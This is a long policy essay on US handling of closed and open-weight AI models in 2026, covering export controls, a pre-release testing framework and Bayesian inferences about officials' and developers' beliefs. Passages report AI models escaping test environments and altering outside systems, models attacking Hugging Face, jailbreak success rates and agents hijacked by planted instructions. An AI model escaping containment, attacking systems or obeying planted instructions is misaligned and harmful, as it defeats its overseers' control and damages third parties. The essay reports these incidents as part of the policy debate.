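In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its two strongest Claude models offline. Less than eight weeks later the White House exempted open-weight models, which nobody can take offline once the weights are public, from a programme for testing advanced AI before release. No single principle explains both decisions. Officials could shut down a closed model by writing to one company, and they wanted American open models to win customers from Chinese ones. Neither reason explains why they would not test an open model before release, when its developer still has the only copy.

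### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had refused to sign a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before the planned ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order told three agencies to write classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary process for sharing models with the government. It expressly does not give anyone the power to license models or approve them in advance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

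Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

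The letter relied on two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered the department's use of these powers new. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, without receiving its technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The rules on military intelligence also concern particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

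The government never published its evidence. Press reports traced the order to an American company's warning that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Outsiders can't check either account, but if Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, and the department acted on a risk that would not have met the NTIA's 2024 marginal-risk test.

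Some people suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found it unclear why Commerce had singled out one company's models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand.

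Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. A customer with employees in Canada had also sued to overturn the order, and the suit was still pending. But Commerce gave up none of the powers it had claimed. Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

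Those tools work on a service that one company runs, but not on weights already published. Nobody has tested whether such a letter could stop a developer from publishing weights it still holds. If dissemination was the danger, publishing the weights of a model like Mythos would have been far worse than a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards, because people who downloaded them would not need a bypass.

### What the June memorandum says about open models

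Trump also signed a directive that month on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mentions open models once, in an instruction to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies" from a range of suppliers. It neither encourages nor restricts publishing weights.

Another clause matters more for open weights, although it does not name them. It requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge. A model that runs on the Pentagon's own computers from downloaded weights meets this condition almost automatically. A closed service meets it only if the contract bars the supplier from shutting it off, which the memorandum also allows for. This gives open models an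 advantage in military purchasing, though weights supplied privately would satisfy the clause just as well.

The memorandum also directs agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, including from "malicious distillation attacks". It treats the abilities of the best closed models as something to keep from rivals.

### The exemption

On 4 August officials showed AI companies the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. A developer can hand over a model up to 30 days before release. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Several unnamed sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, and that it contains a clause denying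 any intention to restrict open models after release. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition.

Chinese open models are also exempt, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026). Officials told the companies that they were considering adding open models to the framework later, Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

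All of this comes from leaks, because the White House decided not to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that generally favours new technology, accepted that the government might need to keep its tests secret but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Smaller developers the White House had not invited did not know what was in the framework.

The definition depends on how a developer releases a model, which produces odd results. Meta began selling Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed service on 5 August, the day after the meeting, and published the weights of a retrained version in October. If officials had thought the model strong enough, the framework would have covered the paid service but not the free download.

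### The reasons officials gave

On the day of the meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted American open-source AI to be competitive and "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) called this one of his clearest public endorsements of open models. He said they were vital to start-ups and developers who might otherwise have no access to advanced systems. He also opposed regulation in general, saying that rules would be out of date within 48 hours, and called for a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government exchange information.

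The White House declined to comment on the framework, so Cairncross's remarks and the arguments in the AI Action Plan are the closest thing to an official defence of the exemption. They explain why officials like open models, but not why officials would rather not test them. Speed is just as much a problem for rules on closed models, and a voluntary 30-day review is the sort of flexible exchange that Cairncross asked for.

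People outside the administration gave a better reason for the exemption. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework works because companies want to stay on good terms with the US government, and that "China doesn't care about that". Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. That is a good reason not to expect Moonshot to submit its models, but it does not apply to Meta, Nvidia or Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open models.

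Testing only American open models would put them at a small disadvantage against Chinese ones, since the review is voluntary and lasts a month at most. The more serious worry for American developers is that the review would become compulsory and the government could then block a release.

### The case for testing open models too

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest case against the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He opposes banning open models as a class, but argues that publishing weights is a separate business choice that should not determine whether a model needs checking. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its closed Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy saw no sense in checking that model but exempting its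 successor just because Meta planned to publish the successor's weights. Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

The Meta model got out because an outside testing firm had set up the environment wrongly, so a government review might not have prevented the accident. The example still supports his claim that open and closed models can misbehave in the same ways.

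MacCarthy answers two common objections. The first is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. His reply understates the difference between open and closed models, because the developer of a closed model can detect and stop such attempts. A stronger reply is that testers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

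The other objection is that the US couldn't enforce a ban on a dangerous open model. Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that people share published weights worldwide in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. Most people who want a model get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on rented servers, and US law can reach those companies. He concedes that it can't easily reach foreign ones, and wants to solve this by requiring safety testing for any model sold in America and by negotiating with China.

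Like a takedown, such a ban would hinder casual misusers much more than capable attackers. But both the objection and the reply concern what to do after publication. If a test found something alarming while an American developer still had the only copy, the developer could decide not to publish, and there would be no other copies to track down.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, attention shifted from open-weight models published by Americans to the Chinese ones Americans download. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models and hinted at responding with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. The industry letter on open weights was part of the campaign against these proposals, which stalled.

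The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies can't export without a licence. Axios said this would effectively cut off American access to their models, which seems too strong. A listing restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a public file sends it nothing. Z.ai was already on the list, under its older name Zhipu, when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model in July. In 2025 the administration had also considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. On 5 August Axios reported that the whole question was "far from resolved".

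The government has since taken narrower steps. In September, the National Security Agency and other agencies warned about distillation by Chinese firms. In October, the government made public an order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies followed. None of these steps stops a private American company from using a Chinese open model.

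Two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, think the government should go further. Their committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models and published a joint report on 20 November. In its foreword, the chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress eventually paid for a $5 billion programme to remove it (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

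The investigators examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three use Chinese models because of their cost, performance, speed and flexibility. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times more per token through an API, and in August 60 percent of American requests on the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but told the committees that it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

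The committees' most alarming evidence concerns hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. The chairmen conclude that it is unsafe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. But their example implies a lag of five months, close to Epoch's estimate of six to seven. It is better evidence that a half-year lead is too short than that the gap has closed.

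The foreword also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If so, this is a case of criminals using open weights, the kind of evidence the NTIA lacked in 2024. Keeping Chinese models out of American companies would not have prevented the break-ins, since the attacker was not an American company.

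Uren found the report vague about the risks to the companies themselves. The committees warn that Chinese models may have flaws that ordinary tests miss, but so may any AI model, and DoorDash already treats the output of its models as untrusted. The committees' fear of dependence is more persuasive. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models from foreigners. Even so, Beijing cannot take back the weights that Americans have already downloaded. This permanence makes open weights dangerous, but it also means that a company that lost access to the next Chinese model could keep using the last one while it looked for a replacement.

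The two chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and having companies keep records of the AI components in their products. Five weeks after Meta published Muse Spark Open, the chairmen also concluded that the United States still had no open model that competed on price and performance. They therefore propose a national initiative to build one. Developers would get public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal agencies as guaranteed customers, and licensed distillation, described as "lawful access to American frontier models for training". Uren likes the plan but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight it.

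The recommendations have no legal force. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so both Republican chairmen will lose their posts in January.

A bill with similar aims, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, had already passed a House subcommittee. Sponsored by the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, it would direct the Commerce Department to identify obstacles to adopting American open models and help remove them. The department would also assess the risks of models from rival countries, including censorship, data security and help with weapons, and publish a comparison with American ones (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026)), but the bill would not ban anything.

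The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused the sponsors of double standards because the bill promotes American open models and publicizes the risks of foreign ones (Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*). The criticism is partly fair, since American open models can also help with weapons or hacking. A subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, its last recorded step, and the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

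### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation, has proposed a way to get better American open models without paying for them. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests requiring any laboratory that uses this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

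The schedule matters because businesses can't plan around occasional releases. American developers publish when it suits them, while Chinese developers publish often and on generous terms. Among models on Hugging Face with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese releases carry one of two standard permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the site's downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 percent. If American releases were regular, competition between hosting companies would push their price down towards the cost of computing, as it has for Chinese models.

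The institute also gives evidence that Chinese models are less safe to build on. In a 2025 government evaluation, common jailbreaks got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times more likely to be hijacked by instructions planted in the material they were reading. Hijacking matters more to a business because a hijacked customer-service agent harms the company that installed it, while jailbreak resistance means little in a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested, so publishing weights does not explain the weakness. The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

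Under this plan, independent evaluators would test an open model before its release, which the White House framework does not provide for. Choosing which models to publish is difficult because they have to be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and not so new that they give away the laboratories' most valuable work. The institute thinks that some models can meet all three conditions, but that the range may be narrow.

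It may be too narrow for the laboratories that matter. To match the best open models on Epoch's index, an American release could be no more than about four months old. Many customers would still be paying OpenAI or Anthropic for a model of that age, and permission to cooperate may not be worth more to the companies than those fees. Publishing four-month-old American models would also give defenders less time to repair their systems, unless the evaluators held back the models with the strongest hacking skills.

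### Could one principle justify both decisions?

Anyone defending both decisions has to explain why Fable 5 needed an emergency shutdown when an equally capable model with public weights would not even need testing.

Enforceability partly explains the different treatment. The owner of a closed model can obey an order the same evening, as Anthropic did, but no one can do the same for published weights. This is a sound reason not to attempt a recall, and it fits the framework's clause about open models "once they've been released." But before publication, an open model is as easy to control as a closed one. The review is also voluntary, so the government would not have to enforce anything.

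The framework applied only to state-of-the-art models. Exempting open models therefore makes a difference only when one is strong enough to qualify, and that is the open model most worth testing. Officials might reply that American open models were too weak to worry about, which was largely true in August 2026, when the strongest of them trailed the closed frontier by a wide margin. But models that weak fell outside the framework anyway, so they didn't need an exemption.

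Competition with China explains more, because a government could reasonably guard the abilities of its best closed models, as a superweapon view suggests, and spread slightly weaker open ones around the world, as a general-purpose-technology view suggests. The concern about distillation, the ban on DeepSeek in federal systems and Cairncross's speech all fit this policy. The June letter doesn't, because it cut off customers in allied countries and in America. It is also unclear whether the exemption helps American developers most. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought it could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted that the best open models are mostly Chinese, and concluded that officials seemed to fear a closed American oligopoly more than Chinese competition. A government test could even help American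 open models sell, since a hospital choosing between Meta's model and Moonshot's might well prefer the one the government had examined.

Industry pressure is one possible explanation for the exemption, and the timing supports it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia met Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump in the week before the framework meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on the framework. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new group that also defended open models. The administration had already favoured open weights for a year, so this doesn't prove that lobbying changed the outcome. But lobbying is the simplest explanation for why the exemption is explicit and covers even the strongest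 models.

The June letter probably followed no principle. The department acted quickly on a warning about one company's product, without the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application gets, and withdrew the order once the company made some promises. A more consistent policy would base a developer's duties on what its model can do. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, takes this approach for the largest and most capable systems. Their developers would have to report safety incidents, write plans for managing severe risks and submit to independent review. In September Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the bill's authors, hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

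## What do the releases show about what developers and officials believe?

Someone who thought a model was a superweapon would not publish it where a rival army could download it. When American developers release weights and officials encourage them, this is evidence that they see AI as a general-purpose technology whose benefits come from wide use. The releases are fairly good evidence that these people did not think these particular models were decisive, but weak evidence that they never expect AI to be decisive. This is because most of the models trailed the best ones, most of the publishers stood to gain from releasing them, and some people want to spread AI because they think it will settle the balance of power.

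### Judging belief by conduct

Zuckerberg has used the same sort of argument against his rivals. In the August 2026 essay on Meta's site, he is puzzled that someone who expects AI to destroy most jobs and leave people with little purpose would hurry to build it. The usual answer is that such a person expects others to build it anyway and would rather be among the leaders. Someone who fears AI could likewise publish a model because rivals have already published an equally good one.

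Conduct is still better evidence of belief than statements, which are easy to make. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open in October, it wrote that "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Three days earlier, it had announced a better model without releasing the weights. Publishing weights is a more serious act than making such a statement, because nobody can undo it.

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. One family rules because it alone has dragons, and it never proposes to give everyone a dragon in the name of safety. The column argues that a company that gives its model to everyone either does not think the model confers that kind of power or does not understand what it has. The columnist suspects that Zuckerberg does not understand.

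### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It compares how likely the evidence would be if one view were true with how likely it would be if the other were. Call the general-purpose-technology view G and the superweapon view S, and suppose for now that a company's leaders hold one or the other:

P(G after publication) = P(publish if G) × P(G) ÷ [P(publish if G) × P(G) + P(publish if S) × P(S)]

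Take an observer who starts undecided, with a probability of one half for each view. Nobody has measured the other probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that a company would publish a trailing model with probability 0.8 if its leaders held the general-purpose view and 0.5 if they held the superweapon view. The second number is fairly high because a model that rivals can already match gives them little. Then:

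0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.62

The observer should move from 50 to about 62 percent. The same sum gives very different answers for other kinds of conduct.

| What the company does | Probability if G | Probability if S | Belief in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a trailing model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Publishes the frontier model itself | 0.3 | 0.02 | 94% |
| Publishes a trailing model and gains commercially | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% |
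| Keeps the frontier model closed | 0.7 | 0.98 | 42% |

Publishing the best model in the world would be strong evidence that a company sees AI as ordinary technology. A company with that view would usually rather sell its best model, which is why the probability that it would publish the model is set at only 0.3, but a company that saw the model as a superweapon would almost never give it away. Publishing a trailing model is little evidence either way if the company makes money by doing so, because people who hold the superweapon view would also have a reason to publish it.

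Keeping the frontier model closed is also weak evidence, because both kinds of company would usually do it. American developers have mostly published trailing models and kept their best ones closed. An observer who sees a company do this should end up at about 53 percent, close to the starting point.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, and it is 1.6 for a trailing model and 15 for a frontier one. An observer who starts at 20 percent would move to 29 percent after the release of a trailing model and to 79 percent after the release of a frontier one.

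Five publications of trailing models, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would move an undecided observer from 50 to 91 percent if they were independent. If one company publishes all five, they are not independent, because whatever commercial reason it had for the first probably applied to the rest. Five releases by companies with quite different businesses would be better evidence.

### What a company's profit conceals

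A company does not bear all the harm that its release might do, so it may publish a model that it believes to be harmful. Commey, whose model of withholding concerns what is best for society, also writes down what a private laboratory would maximise:

U = π − χJ

Here π is the laboratory's profit under a given release policy, J is the total harm it expects, with later harm counting for less, and χ is the share of that harm it takes into account. The laboratory publishes if the extra profit is greater than χ times the extra harm. Dividing by χ gives the most harm its leaders could expect and still choose to publish:

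extra harm < extra profit ÷ χ

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by publishing a model's weights and would bear 1 percent of any resulting harm through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. It would publish if it expected less than $5 billion of extra harm, which is equivalent to a one-in-200 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. If it bore 10 percent of the harm, the limit would be $500 million. Publication therefore shows only that a company's leaders put the expected harm below some limit, which outsiders can't calculate because they know neither the company's gain nor its share of the harm.

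The gap is especially wide for the strategic objection. If a rival army gained from American weights, the country and its allies would bear nearly all of the loss, and the company very little. Executives may care about their country, which would raise χ. They may also persuade themselves that what is good for the company is good for the country, and so publish the weights in the sincere belief that doing so helps the country.

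### Meta

Llama 3.1 is the most informative American release because it came within a point of the best closed model on Epoch's index. The frontier row of the table gives 94 percent, but it doesn't account for Meta's business. Meta sold no access to its models in 2024 and gained if they became cheap, so it had a motive to publish frontier models that most developers lack. Raising the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2 to reflect that motive gives 75 percent. That is a considerable shift, and it concerns what Meta's leaders thought in July 2024 of a model about as good as GPT-4.

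Developers and officials may have viewed later models differently. A person can believe that a 2024 chatbot is not a weapon and that a system built in 2030 will decide wars. Zuckerberg said roughly this in 2025, when he warned that superintelligence would make Meta more careful about what it released.

Meta does not seem to have been very worried about Llama 4 either. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit it to do so. If Meta had thought the models might be dangerous, it would have had good reason to show that it had checked. But Llama 4 was far behind the best models, so this too is weak evidence of how Meta would treat a stronger one.

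Muse Spark Open is weaker evidence of Meta's beliefs than Llama 3.1, because Meta published it 80 days after Moonshot AI published a model of similar ability, and its licence protects Meta's income from large hosting companies. The third row of the table, at 53 percent, fits it well. Meta's conduct around the release is slightly stronger evidence. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, welcomed Chinese use of the model, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Financial Express reports that the licence lets developers use the model to distil smaller ones. A company that saw the weights as a strategic asset might have published them because it had no advantage left to protect, but it would be unlikely to have invited rivals to learn from them.

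Wang keeps Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson reports that Wang gave security and performance as reasons, and that Meta generally does not open its most advanced models. On launch day, Meta had not said whether it would ever publish Wonder's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Since Meta now sells access to Wonder, it would almost certainly have withheld the weights on either view. If the probability of withholding them is 0.95 on one view and 0.98 on the other, the decision lowers an undecided observer's confidence in the first view only from 50 to 49 percent.

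Meta's releases show what Zuckerberg believes, because he can order them, but others at the company may disagree. Platformer reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government for a framework to slow AI development and strengthen oversight. One of them was Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research. About three weeks later, Zuckerberg wrote that slowing American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

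### OpenAI

OpenAI published gpt-oss only after testing whether attackers could train the model to a dangerous level and whether it added much to what Chinese developers had released. The release is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's general view of AI, because a developer that greatly feared AI and one that merely wanted to avoid blame would both run such tests, and either could publish a model that passed. Still, the tests show that OpenAI took the possibility of danger seriously enough to spend time and computing power on it.

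OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it was about to launch GPT-5 and gpt-oss could bring new users to its paid services. Its conduct therefore belongs between the first and third rows of the table, at 53 to 62 percent. OpenAI waited almost six years between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, which fits a company guarding a lead, whatever its reason. The wait ended after DeepSeek had shown that the lead was small.

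OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is more revealing because it went against the company's immediate interest. In August 2026, after saying that Astra might have reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI slowed the release and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Platformer described this as the first time an AI company had publicly said it was limiting its own use of a model. The pause held up OpenAI's own staff, whereas keeping Astra's weights private would have required no sacrifice.

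Suppose a company would take such a step with probability 0.6 if its leaders thought the model could do grave damage, and 0.3 if they did not. The second probability is as high as 0.3 because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks before, and the company needed to look careful. An observer who started at 50 percent should then put the probability that the leaders thought the model was that dangerous at about 67 percent.

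OpenAI's conduct is good evidence that it thinks some models are too dangerous to publish, but poor evidence on whether it shares the superweapon view, that AI gives one country a decisive advantage over others. The company worried that a model could break into computer systems, whether on a criminal's instructions or by itself. A developer can have that worry and still see AI as a general-purpose technology with some hazardous uses, like chemistry, and OpenAI hoped to make the model generally available.

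### Officials

The releases are weaker evidence of what officials believe than of what developers believe. Officials declined to stop the releases and later encouraged them, but a government may leave something alone for many reasons, such as a lack of legal power or proof, or a belief that a rule would be futile. According to Tech Policy Press, the 2025 control on closed weights did not cover open ones because nobody can contain the spread of weights once a developer has published them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right point.

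Suppose officials would leave the weights of trailing models unrestricted with probability 0.95 if they saw AI as a general-purpose technology, and 0.7 if they saw it as a superweapon. An observer who initially thought the two views equally likely would then, after seeing no restrictions, be only 58 percent confident that officials hold the general-purpose view.

The same officials restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, which suggests that they consider AI decisive. People with that view would very probably try to deny a rival the chips needed to make it. People who see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity might also restrict sales, out of general rivalry, but they would have more reason to sell. If the probability of chip controls is 0.9 under the first view and 0.5 under the second, an observer who initially thought the two views equally likely would put the probability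 that officials hold the general-purpose view at 36 percent. Adding the officials' restraint in regulating weights raises this to 43 percent, if the two count as independent evidence.

Restricting chips but not weights makes sense on either view, since a rival needs chips to train its next model. Amodei, who comes close to the superweapon view, argues on Anthropic's site that China makes too few chips to build stronger models than America's without American chips. He relies on the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. His greatest fear is an authoritarian state with stronger AI. He calls chip controls the most efficient way to prevent that, and thinks the danger is the same whether or not the models are open. A government could share his fear and still let Meta publish a model that Chinese developers had already matched.

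The June 2026 order against Anthropic's two models is the clearest sign that some officials see AI as more than ordinary technology. Platformer's columnist concluded that the Trump administration "knew a dragon when they saw one". According to Lawfare, Washington had previously aimed such controls at the chips that developers use for training, and had never before placed them on a model itself.

Officials' later actions suggest that they did not really think the models were a superweapon. If they had, they would probably have kept control of them for longer, but they gave the models back after 18 days in return for promises. In August, they exempted from testing any model whose developer published the weights.

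Officials whose top priority was spreading American AI would probably not have issued the order. Lawfare reports that the day after the order, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. Z.ai must have developed the model beforehand, but it could take advantage of the timing. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington had a kill switch for American models. The officials behind the letter either overlooked these effects or thought the danger justified them.

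By the autumn the White House expressed no public doubt about its support for open-weight models. On 24 November an official told Reuters that its "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for them, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had just intervened in the Nvidia board's decision to reinstate Huang as chief executive, in part because they saw him as the protector of American open models, people familiar with the matter said. The White House did not comment on that connection. If the account is right, Trump used some political capital to support open models, which is better evidence of his views than a speech. It is still evidence that the administration wants cheap American models that start-ups can rely on, which is the reason it gives for its policy.

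Lists and strategies are a poor guide to what officials believe. The White House named 15 technologies as critical to national security in August 2026, and open-weight AI was not among them, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). This could mean that officials do not regard it as strategic, but it could equally mean that they were listing technologies, and "open-weight" describes how a developer releases one.

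### Adoption as a source of power

Many of the people involved believe that AI will do much to determine which countries are powerful, and that the power will go to the country whose models everyone uses. This belief combines parts of the only two views that the calculations so far cover, one that AI is decisive and a state should guard it, the other that AI is useful and a state should spread it.

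*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Just Security, 2026) argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend on closed ones. They will instead adapt open models to their languages and laws and build them into public services and industry. In this view, the country that supplies those models will earn commercial returns and have a lasting influence on security, standards and trust. Developers have already made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

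Just Security acknowledges that downloads do not by themselves become products or revenue. Officials' conduct towards Chinese models nonetheless suggests they believe that adoption gives the supplier power. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to three people cited in a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (The Straits Times, 2026). The aim would be to discourage such use without a new restriction, though it was not clear whether the plan was gaining support. China hawks fear that Beijing wants to make American companies dependent on its models. They would have no reason to mind who supplies Airbnb's customer-service software if they thought adoption gave the supplier no power.

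Zuckerberg's view is close to a superweapon view, but he draws the opposite conclusion about what to do. In his essay on Meta's site, he writes that which nations lead in advanced AI will help determine how far democratic values, prosperity and security prevail, and that the best way to make sure the leading systems carry American values is "to distribute our systems widely". He also fears a single superintelligence that nobody could check, and proposes having many instead.

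Adding this belief changes the arithmetic. Suppose an observer gives equal weight, one third each, to the general-purpose view, the superweapon view, and a third belief that AI is decisive and therefore needs spreading. Suppose also that people with the third belief would publish a frontier model with probability 0.3, as those with the general-purpose view would. After such a release:

general-purpose view: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.02 + 0.3) ≈ 48%

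decisive, so spread it: 0.3 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 48%

decisive, so guard it: 0.02 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 3%

Even the strongest evidence in the earlier table would nearly rule out only that the company wanted to guard AI. The observer would still think it slightly more likely than not that the company saw AI as decisive. Publication is good evidence of what people think a state or company should do with AI, but much weaker evidence of how powerful they expect it to be.

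### Four readings of the record

The boldest reading of the releases is that American leaders do not regard AI as decisive, which fits the release of models that trail the best closed ones but has not been tested lately. Supporters of this reading can point out that two presidents of different parties have let companies give capable models to anyone, including Chinese arms makers, and that no government treats weapons that way. They can add that executives talk about superintelligence but distribute their models like ordinary software. However, no American company has since published a model as close to the best closed one as Llama 3.1 was, so neither the companies nor the government has recently had to decide whether to allow such a release.

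A more cautious reading is that the releases show only that developers and officials believe trailing models are not decisive. Amodei holds roughly this view, and governments export older fighter aircraft on similar reasoning. This reading accounts for Wonder, Astra, the chip controls and gpt-oss.

It explains the behaviour of the closed laboratories less well. If trailing models were harmless and harm were the only consideration, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their old ones. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading laboratories do not open even these, partly because they fear distillation. They may be protecting methods that a rival could learn from an old model, or the income it still brings in.

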